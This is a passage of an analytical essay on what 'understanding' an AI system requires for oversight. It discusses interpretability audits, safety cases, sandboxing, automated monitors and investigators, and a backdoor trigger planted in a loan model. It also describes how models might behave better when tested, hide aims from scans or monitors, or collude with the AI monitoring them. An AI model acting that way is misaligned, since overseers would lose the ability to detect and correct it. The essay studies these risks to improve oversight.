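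Amodei's forecast was more cautious than the goal. He would "bet strongly" on a reliable scan for very advanced models within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. By that count, the researchers had found about 3% at most. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that auditing models was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, perhaps based on interpretability. His remark, which VandeHei and Allen quote, suggests that reliable detection was still some way off.

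Anthropic's recent system cards draw more limited conclusions from internal evidence. Researchers are labelling parts when they infer from a model's activations that it is considering whether it is in a test. If they then suppress those activations and the model misbehaves a little more, they learn the effect of an intervention. A person who knows both still can't predict what the model would do if it had more to gain by misbehaving.

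OpenAI has turned to the safety case, a method from aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies the idea earlier, to training. It proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for the results of its actions. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation and nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

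The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, developers should clean their training data, penalise models that exploit flaws in a test, track whether models recognise when they are being tested, keep records that nobody can alter, and have monitors that can pause a run automatically. They should also attack their own sandboxes (the sealed-off computing environments in which models train) to find gaps. None of this requires anyone to explain how a model works. A good sandbox partly makes up for not understanding the model, though its builders must understand the sandbox and have some idea of what the model can do.

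OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) begins by stating that the company's ability to understand its models "must stay ahead" of their capabilities. The two have no common scale, so it would be hard to tell when understanding had fallen behind. The rest of the post is more specific, stating that OpenAI relies heavily on security and sandboxing during research because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". People can check that claim, and it doesn't depend on how well anyone understands the model.

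### The weakest sense that would support each claim

Different oversight claims need different senses of "understand", and some need surprisingly little.

| Claim | Weakest sense that would support it | What it means for the loan network |
|---|---|---|
| We know how often it errs | Describing, from a fair sample of real cases | The auditor has checked enough decisions, chosen at random |
| We can say why it made this decision | Knowing what would change under intervention, for this one case | The bank knows that Ana would have got the loan with half the debt |
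| It will behave in situations not yet tried | Predicting, with a reason to trust the prediction beyond the tests | Somebody can say how it will treat an unfamiliar employer, and why |
| We would notice a hidden aim | Labelling parts, including those that carry aims nobody suspects | A monitor flags the activity that goes with the trigger |
| We can correct it | Knowing what would change under intervention on the network or its training | Engineers know what retraining would remove the trigger and leave other decisions alone |

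The reason in the third row may be a mechanistic explanation, as it was for the adding network that people compiled from a written procedure. A long record may be enough if the new situations closely resemble old ones.

The fourth row may look too lenient. But a smoke alarm is useful to someone who can't explain combustion, and a reliable label for deceptive activity would be useful in the same way. The difficulty is coverage, because researchers usually test such labels on aims they have planted or thought of. (The loan network has no aims, so the trigger stands in for one.)

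Stopping a system takes less understanding than correcting it. To use the stop button that Article 14 requires, an overseer only has to notice in time that something is going wrong and be able to tell that stopping is safe. Engineers correcting the system have to know what their change will do, including how it will affect decisions that were fine before.

### An argument that changes its meaning halfway

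Someone who reads Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of the audited units in a language model have one main job might reason like this:

1. We understand most of its parts.
2. If we understand most of its parts, we understand what it is doing.
3. So we understand what it is doing.
4. If we understand what it is doing, we can oversee it.
5. So we can oversee it.

Each conclusion would follow if "understand" meant the same thing throughout, but its meaning changes. In line 1, it means people can attach a short, correct label to each part. In line 3, it means they can explain how the parts together produce the model's behaviour. Line 4 is true only if they can also tell when the behaviour will be wrong and how to correct it.

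If "understand" keeps one meaning throughout the argument, a premise fails. If it means labelling, line 2 is acceptable, because someone with the labels can list what is active inside the model at any moment. But line 4 is false, because a person can read that list without realising that the output is a mistake. If "understand" means explaining the mechanism, line 4 is more plausible, though still doubtful given how people did with the pricing model. But the 90% figure no longer supports line 1, because the audit covered only what each part responds to.

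The loan network shows that even a complete set of labels would not be enough. Suppose it has one neuron for each large employer, and somebody has correctly labelled them all, including "Marigold Holdings". The network adds up points and approves any application with a total above zero. Heavy debts subtract up to 10 points and most employers add or subtract less than 1, but Marigold Holdings adds 50. An auditor who reads the labels will see an ordinary list of companies and miss the fraud, because the labels name the neurons but don't give the sizes of their connections.

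The word "we" also changes meaning. In line 1, it refers to a few researchers with access to the weights and months to study them. In line 5, it has to include the people who will oversee the AI, such as a loan officer with a queue of applications.

### Medicines that nobody could explain

Some people would reject the search for deeper understanding because societies manage many things they can't explain, such as medicines. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors prescribed it for decades before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that it works by blocking the production of substances called prostaglandins. Regulators still approve drugs whose mechanism is uncertain if trials show that they are safe and effective.

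This is a strong argument against the view that oversight always requires a mechanistic explanation. But drug regulators don't rely on behavioural description alone. In a randomised trial, patients are assigned at random to get the drug or not, so any consistent difference between the groups is an effect of taking it. Regulators therefore know what changes under intervention, at least on average and for people like those in the trial.

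Medicine also shows the limits of such knowledge. In the late 1950s, companies sold thalidomide as a remarkably safe sedative without properly testing it in pregnancy, and it caused severe malformations in about 10,000 babies. Knowing a mechanism can help people anticipate effects that trials missed. Vane's discovery, for example, helped explain why aspirin harms the stomach, since prostaglandins protect its lining.

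A deliberately poisoned batch of a drug is medicine's version of the Marigold trigger. Trials of the drug's formula wouldn't reveal the poison, and neither would a better theory of the drug. Regulators therefore inspect factories and require tamper-proof seals. The bank could likewise have controlled who could alter its training data, which might have prevented the fraud without anyone understanding the network. Several of OpenAI's guidelines are safeguards of this kind.

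The opposing view is that AI systems able to mislead their overseers differ from drugs because they can behave better when they are being tested. As with people, a good record is weaker evidence when the system knows what its evaluators are looking for. Amodei likens testing a model for deceit by talking to it to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. He grants that the answers could be informative but considers the method obviously unreliable.

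Both sides can be right about different systems. The loan network can't recognise a test or want anything, so the bank can treat it much like a medicine, with controlled tests, protected data and a way to reverse bad decisions. The same approach can measure ordinary errors in a capable language model that acts on its own, but it works badly for showing that the model has no hidden aim. Developers therefore need evidence that the model can't easily shape, or containment that holds whatever its aims are.

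However, internal evidence may not stay reliable. Amodei imagines developers scanning a model, training away what they find and scanning again, as a doctor might use repeated scans to follow a treatment. Unlike medical treatment, though, training that rewards a clean scan could favour a model whose bad aims remain but no longer show. OpenAI's guidelines recognise the same danger with a model's written reasoning. They propose keeping that reasoning from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach models to hide things from monitors.

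### Whether to stop using the word

Another response to this ambiguity is to drop the word "understanding" and name the abilities people need. Instead of requiring an overseer to "properly understand" an AI system, a regulator could require her to find, within a day, at least 18 of 20 wrong decisions planted in a set of 1,000. Anyone could check whether she had done it. The required abilities could also differ between overseers.

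Fleisher takes the opposite view, that understanding should be the basic concept. The alternatives, "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability", are no clearer, and some critics think the confusion over them casts doubt on the research itself. He would define all three in terms of understanding. For example, he would call a system transparent if the relevant people, including those its decisions affect, can understand it. The advantage of this approach is that philosophers have already worked out a good deal about understanding, including when a simplified explanation can provide it.

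For laws and safety cases, the list of abilities is better, because somebody has to decide whether a bank or a developer has complied. But the list covers only a sample of the abilities people want from an overseer. They care whether she can find 18 planted errors because they hope she would also find errors that nobody planted. It is natural to call whatever justifies that hope her understanding of the system. An overseer who has practised on the same 20 errors can pass without that understanding, so a regulator who uses such tests should change the planted errors often and keep them secret.

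### When another AI does the understanding

As the volume of evidence grows, the ability that matters may be another AI's ability to interpret it. OpenAI's monitoring already works this way, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Classifiers read a model's internal activity at every word or word fragment it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The investigators examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert is about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring an activity adds 20% to the computing power it uses.

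This is fast enough to have mattered in July, when the attack on Hugging Face ran for days. But the staff understand only the alert. If an investigator reports that an agent copied a password file at 14:05, they can check the log. If the investigator reports nothing, they have nothing specific to check. So people can catch this kind of monitor's false alarms much more easily than its misses.

Labels have the same problem. Anthropic used an AI to label its 30 million features. At one minute per label, a person would need 500,000 hours to check them all, or about 250 working years. Checking 1,000 at random takes about 17 hours and is enough to estimate the overall error rate to within about 3 percentage points. But if the AI had mislabelled just 30 features, accidentally or deliberately, the sample would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including any of them.

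Relying on a second AI is reasonable when its work is easier to check than the original problem. A formal proof is the ideal case, and an AI investigator that cites exact lines in a log comes fairly close. If the investigator only gives a verdict, people need a separate reason to trust it, such as a high rate of finding misbehaviour planted to test it. That reason is weaker if the investigator and the model it watches come from the same developer and had similar training, because they may have the same blind spots or, at worst, the same aims.

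The AI Act allows some of the work of understanding an AI system to be delegated to tools. The European Commission's text of Article 14 requires that "natural persons" (human beings) can effectively oversee a high-risk system, so a bank could not comply by having one AI understand another with no person overseeing them. But it lets overseers take account of the "interpretation tools and methods available" and sets no limit on how much of the interpreting those tools may do.
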